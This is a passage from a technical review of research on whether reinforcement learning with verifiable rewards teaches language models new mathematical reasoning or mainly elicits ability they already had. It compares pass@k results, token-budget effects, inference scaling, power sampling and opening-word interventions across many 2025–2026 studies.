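Training had uneven effects on two AIME problems that the starting model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Ideal reweighting would have raised both success rates.

Some of the 33 losses must be bad luck, because a model with a 1 in 128 chance of solving a problem will fail 128 times in a row 37% of the time. However, when Chen Yang drew 4,352 answers to each of 22 problems that ProRL had lost in an earlier test, 13 stayed unsolved. For nine persistent cases, Yang also gave the model the beginning of a correct solution, but even with the first 4,096 tokens it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

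Yang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways and tested each version on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. The four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did. A version trained by SFT on 1,405 reference solutions still solved 24 more problems than the base model at 4,096 attempts. With one attempt, however, it gained 12 points, while one of the GRPO versions gained 23.

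Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either DAPO or SFT. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% at one attempt and SFT scored 36.0%. At 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. SFT's advantage fits the theory, because reference solutions contain information that a pass/fail reward doesn't. The losses vary widely between these experiments, from under 1% of problems in Yang's to 8 points here.

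### Lucky guesses in mathematics

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer on about 64% of problems.

Results in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) fit this concern. On AIME 2025, the model's lead over the SFT model it started from shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128. On a recent set of programming problems, where a guess rarely passes all the tests, the lead at k = 128 was still 5 points. But Yue and colleagues had found that base models catch up in programming too, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

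Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, chain-of-thought pass@k (CoT-pass@k), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It is calculated like pass@k, but an answer counts as correct only if both the result and the reasoning are correct. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters judged each chain of thought several times. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, caught up with DAPO-32B on ordinary pass@k, but DAPO-32B kept a clear lead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The base model can't have memorised the AIME 2025 answers, because its training data ended before the contest took place.

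They also give an argument for why training that checks only the final answer should improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and s the share of answers with sound reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of a soundly reasoned answer is

(1 − s)(α − β) / σ

which is positive if α is greater than β. This will usually be true, but Wen and colleagues accept that a base model may have bad habits that happen to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce them. The argument also covers only the problems in training.

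On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the trained model's advantage was less clear because the base model found sound solutions within a few tries. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. The judge can also make mistakes. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing lenient and strict ways of combining its verdicts, but with a thousand answers to each problem, even rare mistakes can change the count. The judge may also be more likely to accept a trained model's tidy solution than a base model's messy one.

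*Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that the way a model answers can matter as much as its training. The starting model had a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. With 192 attempts at each of 50 hard problems, it found a right answer with sound reasoning for 5 problems with the mode off and 25 with it on. After reinforcement learning, those numbers rose to 26 and 30. Comparing only the results with the mode off would show a fivefold gain in sound reasoning, but switching on the thinking mode brings nearly all of that gain without reinforcement learning. So a higher CoT-pass@k after training doesn't rule out elicitation.

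### Longer training

Reinforcement learning may also need more time to discover anything new. ProRL, a 2025 project with researchers at Nvidia, trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual and on several kinds of task. The team used a KL penalty and periodically reset its reference model to keep the answers from becoming too uniform. They reported that prolonged training expanded what the model could solve, and suggested that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration began.

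Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, later tested its models with thousands of attempts on many tasks, and the results were mixed. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model solved 96% with one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, which supports the claim of wider coverage. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

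Across all 3,404 questions, the first ProRL model solved 36 that its starting model never solved and lost 163 that the starting model had solved. The second version gained 48, 39 of them outside mathematics, and lost 175. Long training can therefore extend coverage in some areas, but both versions lost between three and five questions for each one they gained.

In more ordinary runs, extra steps alone seem unlikely to reverse this. Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run for 300 steps, again from a distilled model, and pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Compared with the starting model, the trained model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 at step 30. By step 300, it had gained only 5 and lost 61.

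### The choice of training problems

Training problems can be too easy for the model to learn from or too hard for it to get any reward. Test problems can also be too easy to show a gain. Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, which leaves almost no room for coverage to grow.

Some of the clearest gains come from less familiar tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the SFT model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model didn't, and missed one that the SFT model solved. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning widened the range of problems the model could solve, but it doesn't show how the original model, before SFT, would have done with the same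 number of attempts.

*KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, reports that the trained model's best of two attempts beats the starting model's best of sixteen, and takes this as evidence that the model learned something beyond what the starting model knew. But sixteen attempts are too few to establish this. In the worked example above, the trained model's best of two (49.5%) also beats the base model's best of twelve (46%), yet the base model is far ahead by the sixty-fourth attempt. The same caution applies to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), in which reinforcement learning on an unfinished base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K.

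Developers can also change what the training rewards. Ordinary RLVR marks each answer separately, so raising one problem's success rate from 80% to 90% adds as much to the average reward as raising another's from zero to 10%. Developers can instead reward a set of k answers if any of them is right. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance of a reward is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises that chance by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. With k = 8, this factor is 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and less than one millionth for a problem it solves 90% of the time. Training then concentrates on the hard problems, because making a mostly solved one more reliable adds almost nothing to the reward.

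*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports larger gains from pass@k training than from ordinary training, both on tasks like those in training and on others. On maze puzzles, values of k from 4 to 16 all worked, though higher values slowed learning until the researchers raised the learning rate. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) continues this line of work and tests its models with up to 256 attempts. Such rewards make better use of rare successes, but they still provide no training signal when all the sampled answers are wrong.

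### A curriculum with a teacher

Boundary-aware Curriculum RL, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gets past that obstacle by using solutions from a teacher model. Training has three rounds. Each round starts with 256 attempts at every training problem, to find the ones the model solves rarely or never. The teacher writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the model trains on those solutions by SFT. The model then trains with GRPO on a mix of problems that includes hard ones but also enough solvable ones to produce rewards.

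Across five starting models, most of them already post-trained, the curriculum raised pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The curriculum also raised every model's average pass@1. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After training with the curriculum, the models solved the problem in 226 of those cases, but they failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

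Cai and colleagues did not test the curriculum without the teacher, or the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so we don't know how much each contributed. Over the three rounds, each model saw between 60 and 103 of the teacher's solutions. That is too few to teach much mathematics, but LIMA showed that small sets can change how a model answers. The teacher was also instructed to check its work midway and to explore a second approach, and both habits could help on many problems. This is good evidence that a little distillation combined with reinforcement learning can extend coverage, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

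Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning, scored only 15.2% on MATH500 at one attempt and failed every AIME 2024 problem. A reasoning model that scores this low is probably running out of tokens or giving its answers in the wrong format, and Cai and colleagues don't state their token limit. Training that fixed either problem would raise pass@256 without adding mathematical skill. With another starting model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR beat the curriculum at 256 attempts on two of the three tests.

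### Attempts, computing and checkers

A common objection is that coverage at k = 1,024 is useless to someone who can't tell which answer is right. Taking the most common answer helps only if that answer is right, and a model that is right 5% of the time may well give a particular wrong answer more often. Yue and colleagues accept this, but say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical value, so the objection doesn't weaken their argument about where a skill came from. When answers can be checked easily and reliably, as with formal proofs, wide coverage is also useful in itself.

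Two models given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of computing. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the standard estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2ND arithmetic operations to process or write D tokens. If a trained model writes 5,000 tokens per answer and its base model writes 500, 100 attempts by the trained model take as much computing as 1,000 by the base model. Comparing both at k = 100 then favours the trained model. If training shortens the answers, the comparison favours the base model. Training also takes about 6ND operations for the tokens in each update, on top of the sampling.

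If a base model solves a problem with sound reasoning within k attempts, it could already reach a solution with that many attempts. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model with a success rate of about 1% can still fail 256 times in a row. Problems that only the trained model solves also need checking. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 144 such physics problems from tests with eight attempts each, and only 3.5% held up on resampling or reading.

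Even a clear result about single problems may not carry over to longer tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right 5% of the time and the trained model 90%. Pass@k on each step would show that the base model could already do all of them. But the trained model completes the whole task in about 12% of attempts, while the base model's chance is about 1 in 10^26. Unless something checks the work after each step, training that only elicits existing ability on the steps would count as creating a new capability on the whole task.

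## Token budgets: gains from finishing in time and from longer reasoning

Every test limits how long an answer may be, and an answer that hits the limit before it reaches a result usually scores zero. A trained model can therefore gain points without reasoning any better, by finishing more answers within the limit. It can also gain points by reasoning for longer than its starting model, which takes more compute at every use. In Chen Yang's tests, whether DeepScaleR-1.5B's starting model overtook it depended on the limit.

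### Splitting a gain into three parts

Shan Yang compared twenty publicly released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with reinforcement learning, with the models they had started from. The starting models already wrote long chains of thought, and distillation had widened the range of problems they could solve. Each model answered every problem eight times. Yang scored the answers at budgets of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, at the token limit used in each model's training, and at the next larger budget, up to 64,000. The main tests were MATH500 and 300 physics problems. The models had trained mostly on mathematics, so the physics problems test transfer to another subject.

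Let f be the share of answers that finish within the budget and a the share of finished answers that are right. The score with one attempt is then f · a. If training changes f₀ to f₁ and a₀ to a₁, Yang divides the change into

finishing: F = (f₁ − f₀) · a₁

reliability: P = f₀ · (a₁ − a₀)

which add up to f₁a₁ − f₀a₀.

Yang then separates out reach, meaning problems that only one of the two models can solve. A problem counts as unsolved if a model finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. Let U₀ be the problems the starting model left unsolved, U₁ those the trained model left unsolved, s₀ and s₁ the two models' success rates on a problem, and n the number of problems in the test. Then

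reach = (sum of s₁ over U₀ − sum of s₀ over U₁) / n

The subtraction corrects for bad luck in the eight attempts, which affects both models. Yang calculates the finishing and reliability parts on the problems outside U₀, and adjusts the reliability part so that the three parts add up to the total change.

ProRL v2, the second version of Nvidia's long-trained small model, is an example. Under ProRL v2's training limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model finished 45% of its physics answers, and Yang's figures imply that about 43.4% of those were right. ProRL v2 finished 99%, of which about 37.6% were right. Finishing more answers added 20.3 points (0.54 × 37.6), lower reliability subtracted 2.6 (0.45 × 5.8), and reach added nothing. The total gain was just under 18 points, all of it from finishing.

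The fall in reliability is misleading, because the problems a model newly finishes tend to be harder. When Yang measured reliability only on problems that both models finished at least seven times out of eight, reliability contributed a gain of 2.3 points and finishing contributed 15.5. In the formulas, answers that are both newly finished and newly right also count toward finishing. Counting them toward reliability instead seldom changes which part is larger.

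### Mostly finishing at short budgets, mostly reliability at long ones

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models finished between 12% and 65% of their physics answers. At these limits, changes in how often models finished accounted for 82% of the change in scores across physics and mathematics. That figure includes losses as well as gains, because some models had learned to write longer answers and did worse under a short limit.

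A model that can't finish in 4,000 tokens might not know how to solve the problem. To check, Yang used half of the answers to pick problems on which the trained model finished more often and scored higher than the starting model, and the other half to measure scores on those problems. At 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. On problems picked at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 65%, and the extra tokens raised the starting models from 38% to 59%. So most of the advantage at short budgets disappears when the starting model gets more tokens.

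For sixteen of the twenty models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the token limit used in training. At those limits, reliability rose in all sixteen trained models, by 3.2 points on average, while changes in how often they finished added only 0.2 points. QuestA, one of the sixteen, finished less often than its starting model (81% against 98%) but still gained about 2 points overall.

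Some of this reliability is a matter of grading. Yang sampled 40 problems that a trained model got right more often than its starting model, and in 12 of them the right and wrong answers differed only in form or in how the checker had marked them. For 26 of the others, a language model picked out the step that decided the result, and a second reading found that step in the starting model's other answers every time. The starting models' wrong answers often contained the step too, but in 17 of the 26 cases they didn't carry it through. This looks like fairly pure elicitation, in which the model learns to complete arguments it could already begin.

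Reach was at most 2.1 points on each of four test sets, and averaged 0.3 on the main physics set. Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics, in some runs with help on how to set up the problems. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this model's gain on new problems also came from finishing in time.

But the low figure for reach depends heavily on how reach is defined. A problem counts as unsolved only if the starting model finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. If it solves none but leaves at least one unfinished, any gain on that problem is credited to finishing or reliability. Such problems supply more than a third of ProRL v2's gain, and counting them as unsolved would raise its reach from about zero to 6.7 points. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models of ProRL v2 and two other models with tight limits solved 37 of 84 such problems, so the extra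 tokens explain fewer than half of these cases. Yang counters that the starting models' answers nearly always contained the deciding step, but that claim again relies on a language model's reading of the answers.

Eight attempts are also too few to show what a model can do with hundreds. Eighteen of the twenty models have at most 7 billion parameters, and four of the five with 7 billion or more showed more reach than any smaller one, partly because their starting models' answers were marked more strictly. Yang worked alone and checked only a sample of the readings by hand. Distillation had already given the starting models many of the reasoning habits that they might otherwise have had to learn through reinforcement learning. The study is therefore strong evidence about reinforcement learning on a distilled reasoning model, but weaker evidence about a case like R1-Zero, which started from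 a model that had only been pretrained.

### Models that learn their training limit

Yang advises comparing a trained model with its starting model at or above the training limit, because a model that has learned to write at length looks worse than it is below that limit. But a comparison exactly at the limit can mislead in the other direction. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small reasoning models with GRPO under limits that cut off most of their answers to AIME problems. They then tested the models with much larger budgets. These are AIME scores for one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, after several kinds of training. The reinforcement learning used a limit of 8,000 tokens:

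| Training | 4k tokens | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| GRPO | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 8.9 | 32.4 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, with an answer demanded at the limit | 0.1 | 7.0 | 31.6 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| SFT on its own naturally short solutions | 0.3 | 7.8 | 30.3 | 63.5 | 83.0 |
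| SFT on its own solutions, cut short | 7.1 | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 40.4 |

With an 8,000-token budget, the model trained with GRPO scores 41 points higher than its starting model, but with 64,000 tokens it scores 22 points lower. It rarely uses the extra tokens. With the 64,000-token budget, models trained at the 8,000-token limit wrote about 6,200 tokens per AIME answer on average, compared with 27,300 for the starting model. The reversal appeared in all 18 main runs, which covered three models, two limits for each and three random seeds.

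The cause seems to be how training treats answers that it cuts off. Ordinary GRPO scores them zero, so long reasoning rarely earns a reward, even if it would have reached a correct result. The last two rows of the table support this explanation. SFT on solutions that ended early without being cut off left long reasoning intact, while SFT on solutions that the researchers had cut short did even more damage than GRPO. A KL penalty protected some of the model's performance at long budgets but lost nearly half of the gain at 8,000 tokens. No variant kept both the gain at 8,000 tokens and the performance at long budgets.

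A token limit can also be too short for a model to learn from. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed negligible when the limit was far below the length a model needed to reach a solution, because almost no answers earned a reward. Gains levelled off once the limit passed about one and a half times that length.

Zavidnyi and colleagues also tested whether the gain at short budgets came only from stopping in time. They interrupted the starting model at 4,000 tokens and made it answer. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, its score rose by 56 points, so it had often worked out the answer already and kept writing. On AIME, the interruption added only 9 points, whereas training with a 4,000-token limit had added 35. Most of the AIME gain must therefore come from reaching a solution in fewer tokens.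 Finishing rates alone would not reveal this real improvement, because they also rise when a model merely stops sooner after finding the answer.

They also tried the reverse, deleting the trained model's final answer and adding the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its AIME score at 64,000 tokens didn't change. This suggests that the model had lost more than the habit of writing at length, but the test was mild because it added fewer than 3,000 tokens, and the starting model used about 27,000.

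### Gains that cost more at every use

When the token limit is high, reinforcement learning usually makes answers longer, as it did with R1-Zero. The trained model may then score higher mainly because it uses more compute on each question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate how much of the gain this explains.

Ord used public test results for Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which people can run with longer or shorter reasoning. Its accuracy rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it uses. Ord assumed that Anthropic had trained 3.7 from the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and extended the line back to the number of tokens that the older model used. The gap between the line and the older model's score is the gain at equal length. The rest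 of the improvement comes with reasoning up to 30 times as long.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain with longer reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |

An earlier estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI divided the gain about equally between training and longer output. They measured the effect of training by running the reasoning model with its thinking mode off. Ord points out that even in that mode the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the older model, so part of the gain they credited to training also came from length.

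Ord's figures come from one pair of models, and only Anthropic knows whether the older model was the starting point for the newer one. Ord notes that if Anthropic also improved the pretraining, the share due to reinforcement learning at equal length would be even smaller. A straight-line trend also can't continue as scores approach 0% or 100%, which matters most for the AIME test, but Ord found that longer reasoning still accounted for the larger share of the gain when he used a curved trend.

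The second column doesn't show that the older model would have gained 28 points on MATH by writing 30 times as much. Nobody tested that, and other evidence suggests that extra length alone does little. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) fixed the opening words of a base model's answers. The most effective opening raised the model's MATH500 score even when it had the same number of tokens with and without that opening, from 1,000 upwards. Some other openings led to answers twice as long as that one did, but gave lower scores than no fixed opening. So the further gain in Ord's table probably needs both the training and the tokens, and crediting all of it to either would be arbitrary. Ord agrees that the training taught the model to use longer reasoning productively. The argument is about who pays, because a developer pays to train a model once, while its users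 pay for longer answers every time.

Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used a chart that OpenAI had published with o1 to compare the returns from more training and from longer answers. A hundredfold increase in the compute used for answers (inference compute) raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% would need 10,000 times as much training. A later OpenAI chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over about that range of training.

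Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes with longer reasoning, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and the slopes are estimated from only a handful of points. Better training methods can also change the slopes. In one study of reinforcement learning at a much smaller scale, performance rose more than twice as steeply with an improved method as with GRPO. The reply also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. If so, comparing slopes misses the main benefit, because the comparison only covers scores that can be reached both by adding training compute and by adding inference compute. But Epoch AI offers no controlled experiment to support that claim, and the repeated-sampling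 results show that an ability a model rarely displays can easily be mistaken for one it lacks.

### Shortening long reasoning

Longer reasoning doesn't always help, even after training. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. In many experiments, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens. Without a length penalty, its answers were over 12,000 tokens long and it scored 19.5%.

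Nohara and colleagues found an explanation for this. As answers grew longer, the most common answer to a problem was right more often, but individual answers differed from it more often. A user who takes a single answer may do better with shorter answers, while one who samples many and picks the most common may prefer longer ones.

The relationship between response length and accuracy also depends on the problem's difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) grouped questions from GSM8K and MATH500 by how often a model solved them. For questions it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near the usual length of a correct answer. For easier and harder questions, accuracy varied little with length. Length may not cause these differences in accuracy, because a model that gets stuck tends to write more.

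Some long reasoning can therefore be cut with little loss. With a 64,000-token budget, the Qwen3.5-4B model that Zavidnyi and colleagues had trained at 8,000 tokens wrote 4,560 tokens per GPQA answer, compared with the starting model's 11,150, and scored 2.2 points lower. On programming problems, it wrote 8,310 tokens instead of 38,320 and scored 1 point lower. However, the starting model still hit the 64,000-token limit on 45% of the programming problems and might have gained a larger lead with a bigger budget. On AIME, where the starting model made good use of its extra tokens, the trained model scored more than 20 points lower.

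Newer models also need fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because its tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year, which makes the burden Ord describes look more temporary. But OpenAI may also have changed the model's pretraining and size, so the comparison doesn't show that post-training alone can shorten reasoning this much. Epoch AI adds that small models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in wider use, so benchmark prices may exaggerate the fall in cost.

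### Working without written steps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for the next step, so a longer text allows more steps in sequence. According to theoretical work that Zavidnyi and colleagues cite, a model can't solve some problems without these extra steps.

Switching off a model's thinking mode is a poor test of what it can do without written reasoning, since Sonnet 3.7 then reasoned in its visible answer instead. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt used a stricter test, in which models must answer easy mathematics problems immediately, with no written reasoning. From the results, Greenblatt estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. The aim is to gauge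 how much reasoning a model can do without leaving a readable record.

Epoch AI describes this ability as growing exponentially from model to model, but says that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be driving the growth, which may require larger models. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly improves what a model does with written steps. However, Epoch AI's view is only an impression from comparing released models, and such comparisons can't separate the effects of training and size. Running Greenblatt's questions on the same model before and after reinforcement learning would be a much better test.

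Even if that test found no improvement, it wouldn't make the gain superficial. Most people who can divide 48,729 by 37 need a pencil and paper, because long division involves writing down the remainders, and we still say they can divide. Paper doesn't help someone who never learned the method, just as extra tokens did little for the models that researchers merely pushed into writing more. A model that has learned to break a problem into steps, carry the results forward and catch its own mistakes has a skill, provided it writes the steps itself and the budget is one that people would allow in practice.

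The dependence is a better reason for doubt when the steps add nothing, as when Qwen3.5-4B could answer many GPQA questions at 4,000 tokens but kept writing. Training it to stop there is useful but teaches it no science. Doubt is also reasonable when the starting model catches up once it has more time, as Yang's starting models did with 64,000 tokens on the problems picked out at 4,000. The value of a gain can also depend on the user's token budget. On AIME problems, the trained version of Qwen3.5-4B is much better with 8,000 tokens, but the original is the better choice with 64,000.

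## Interventions on the model: how small is the change that produces the gain?

A more direct way to find out what training changed is to make one small change to how the base model writes, leave everything else alone, and see how much of the trained model's gain comes back. The usual measure is the recovery rate:

R = (score with the change − base score) / (trained model's score − base score)

If the base model scores 10%, the trained model 20% and the altered base model 17%, R is 70%. The values of R for different changes needn't add up to 100%, because two changes may correct the same mistakes. R can also go above 100% or below zero, and it is unreliable when the gain from training is small.

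A high recovery rate is evidence of latent ability only if the change doesn't itself supply the ability. Making a model begin its answer with "Alright" supplies no mathematical ability, but letting the trained model choose some of the words might.

### Sharpening the base model's own preferences

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely answers even more likely, the same effect should be possible without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to achieve this with power sampling, which aims to draw each complete answer y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is its probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. At α = 4, their usual setting, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

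Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it adjusts one token at a time. Suppose that an answer starting with A has one possible continuation, with a probability of 0.4, and an answer starting with B has three, each with a probability of 0.2. At α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the total probability of each first token, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so it usually starts with B. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer before adding them up, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so it usually starts with A, which leads to the most likely complete answer. Karan and Du think this helps with reasoning because a step can look promising but not lead to a good answer.

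Nobody can add up p(y)^α over all possible answers, so they approximate it by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. A program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]), where q is the chance that rewriting turns one version into the other.
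4. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block.

The procedure needs no checker and no training data. On a typical MATH500 answer, it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later versions are faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a method that takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling. The method in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves time by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain.

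Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% on MATH500 with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO, so power sampling recovered 87% of the gain. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%, but GRPO had trained only on mathematics. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, was enough to raise the MATH500 score to 69.0% and recover 67% of the gain.

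Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried power sampling on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised the single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Their figures imply that the base model scored about 10.9% with power sampling and 11.7% when it always chose the most likely token. Power sampling also raised the share of answers that never reached a result from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text can be very probable under a language model, so a method that favours probable text may produce more of it.

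On MATH500, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain in three pairs of models. This is far below Karan and Du's 87%, partly because Zhang and colleagues already sampled their base models at a temperature of 0.6. On AIME, they may also have used too few rewrites. They allowed much longer answers but kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, so each block was longer and probably needed more rewrites.

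Even so, the failure on AIME doesn't refute the view that RLVR reweights the base model's answers. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that p(y)^α is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if the reward is

R(y) = β(α − 1) · log p(y)

So power sampling in effect rewards a model for being confident, while RLVR rewards it for being correct. The two have similar effects when the model's most likely answers are correct, which happens much more often on MATH500 than on AIME. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation because it finds that the effect of more sharpening depends on how the model scores its correct answers relative to its incorrect ones. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports that sharpening can make a vote among several answers less accurate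 even while it puts more probability on correct solutions.

Talwar and colleagues also doubt that the gains come from the power distribution. They found that, with realistic amounts of computing, the sampling methods remain far from that distribution and mostly search for likely text. A simpler method, which regularly keeps the most likely partial answers and copies them, reproduced most of the gains. When they trained models to match the power distribution much more closely, the results were better than low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks.

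### A different first word

A much smaller change did better on the same AIME problems. The trained model in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues consistently opens with "Alright, I have this problem", whereas the base model starts in many different ways. When the researchers made the base model begin with "Alright" and let it write the rest, its score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. That share is rough, because the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and the opening "Alright, I" raised it only to 11.6%.

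*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports larger effects. The researchers listed openings that the base model was already likely to produce and, without using the correct answers, chose the one after which its answers agreed with each other most. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". It raised the MATH500 score from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Their own reinforcement learning run on Olmo raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the trained and base models made similar predictions when given the same text to continue.

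Starting an answer with "Okay" helps Olmo because its developers added artificially generated reasoning examples late in pretraining, and 83% of them open with that word. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout these examples and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. Answers that began with "Chicken" then scored 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited examples.

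This is some of the best evidence for elicitation, because one or two words can't contain the mathematics needed to solve hundreds of different problems. But reinforcement learning may have elicited a skill that Olmo learned from the many worked examples of long reasoning its developers had already trained it on, not from ordinary web text. The effect also depends on the model, since none of the openings the researchers tested on Llama-3.1-8B worked.

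### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

To find out what else training had changed, Zhang and colleagues gave both models the same partial answer at every step. If the two models had the same most likely next token, the base model sampled the next token. If not, they used the trained model's choice. These substitutions, made at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%).

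| Method on 120 AIME problems | One attempt | 16 attempts | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 | 35% |
| Same start, then the base model's own top choice where the models differ | 14.7 | 36.7 | 51% |
| Trained model's choice where the models differ | 18.4 | 43.3 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 | 100% |

The third row controls for the possibility that taking the most likely token instead of sampling helps by itself. This added only 1.5 points to the effect of "Alright", and the rest of the gain required the trained model's token choices.

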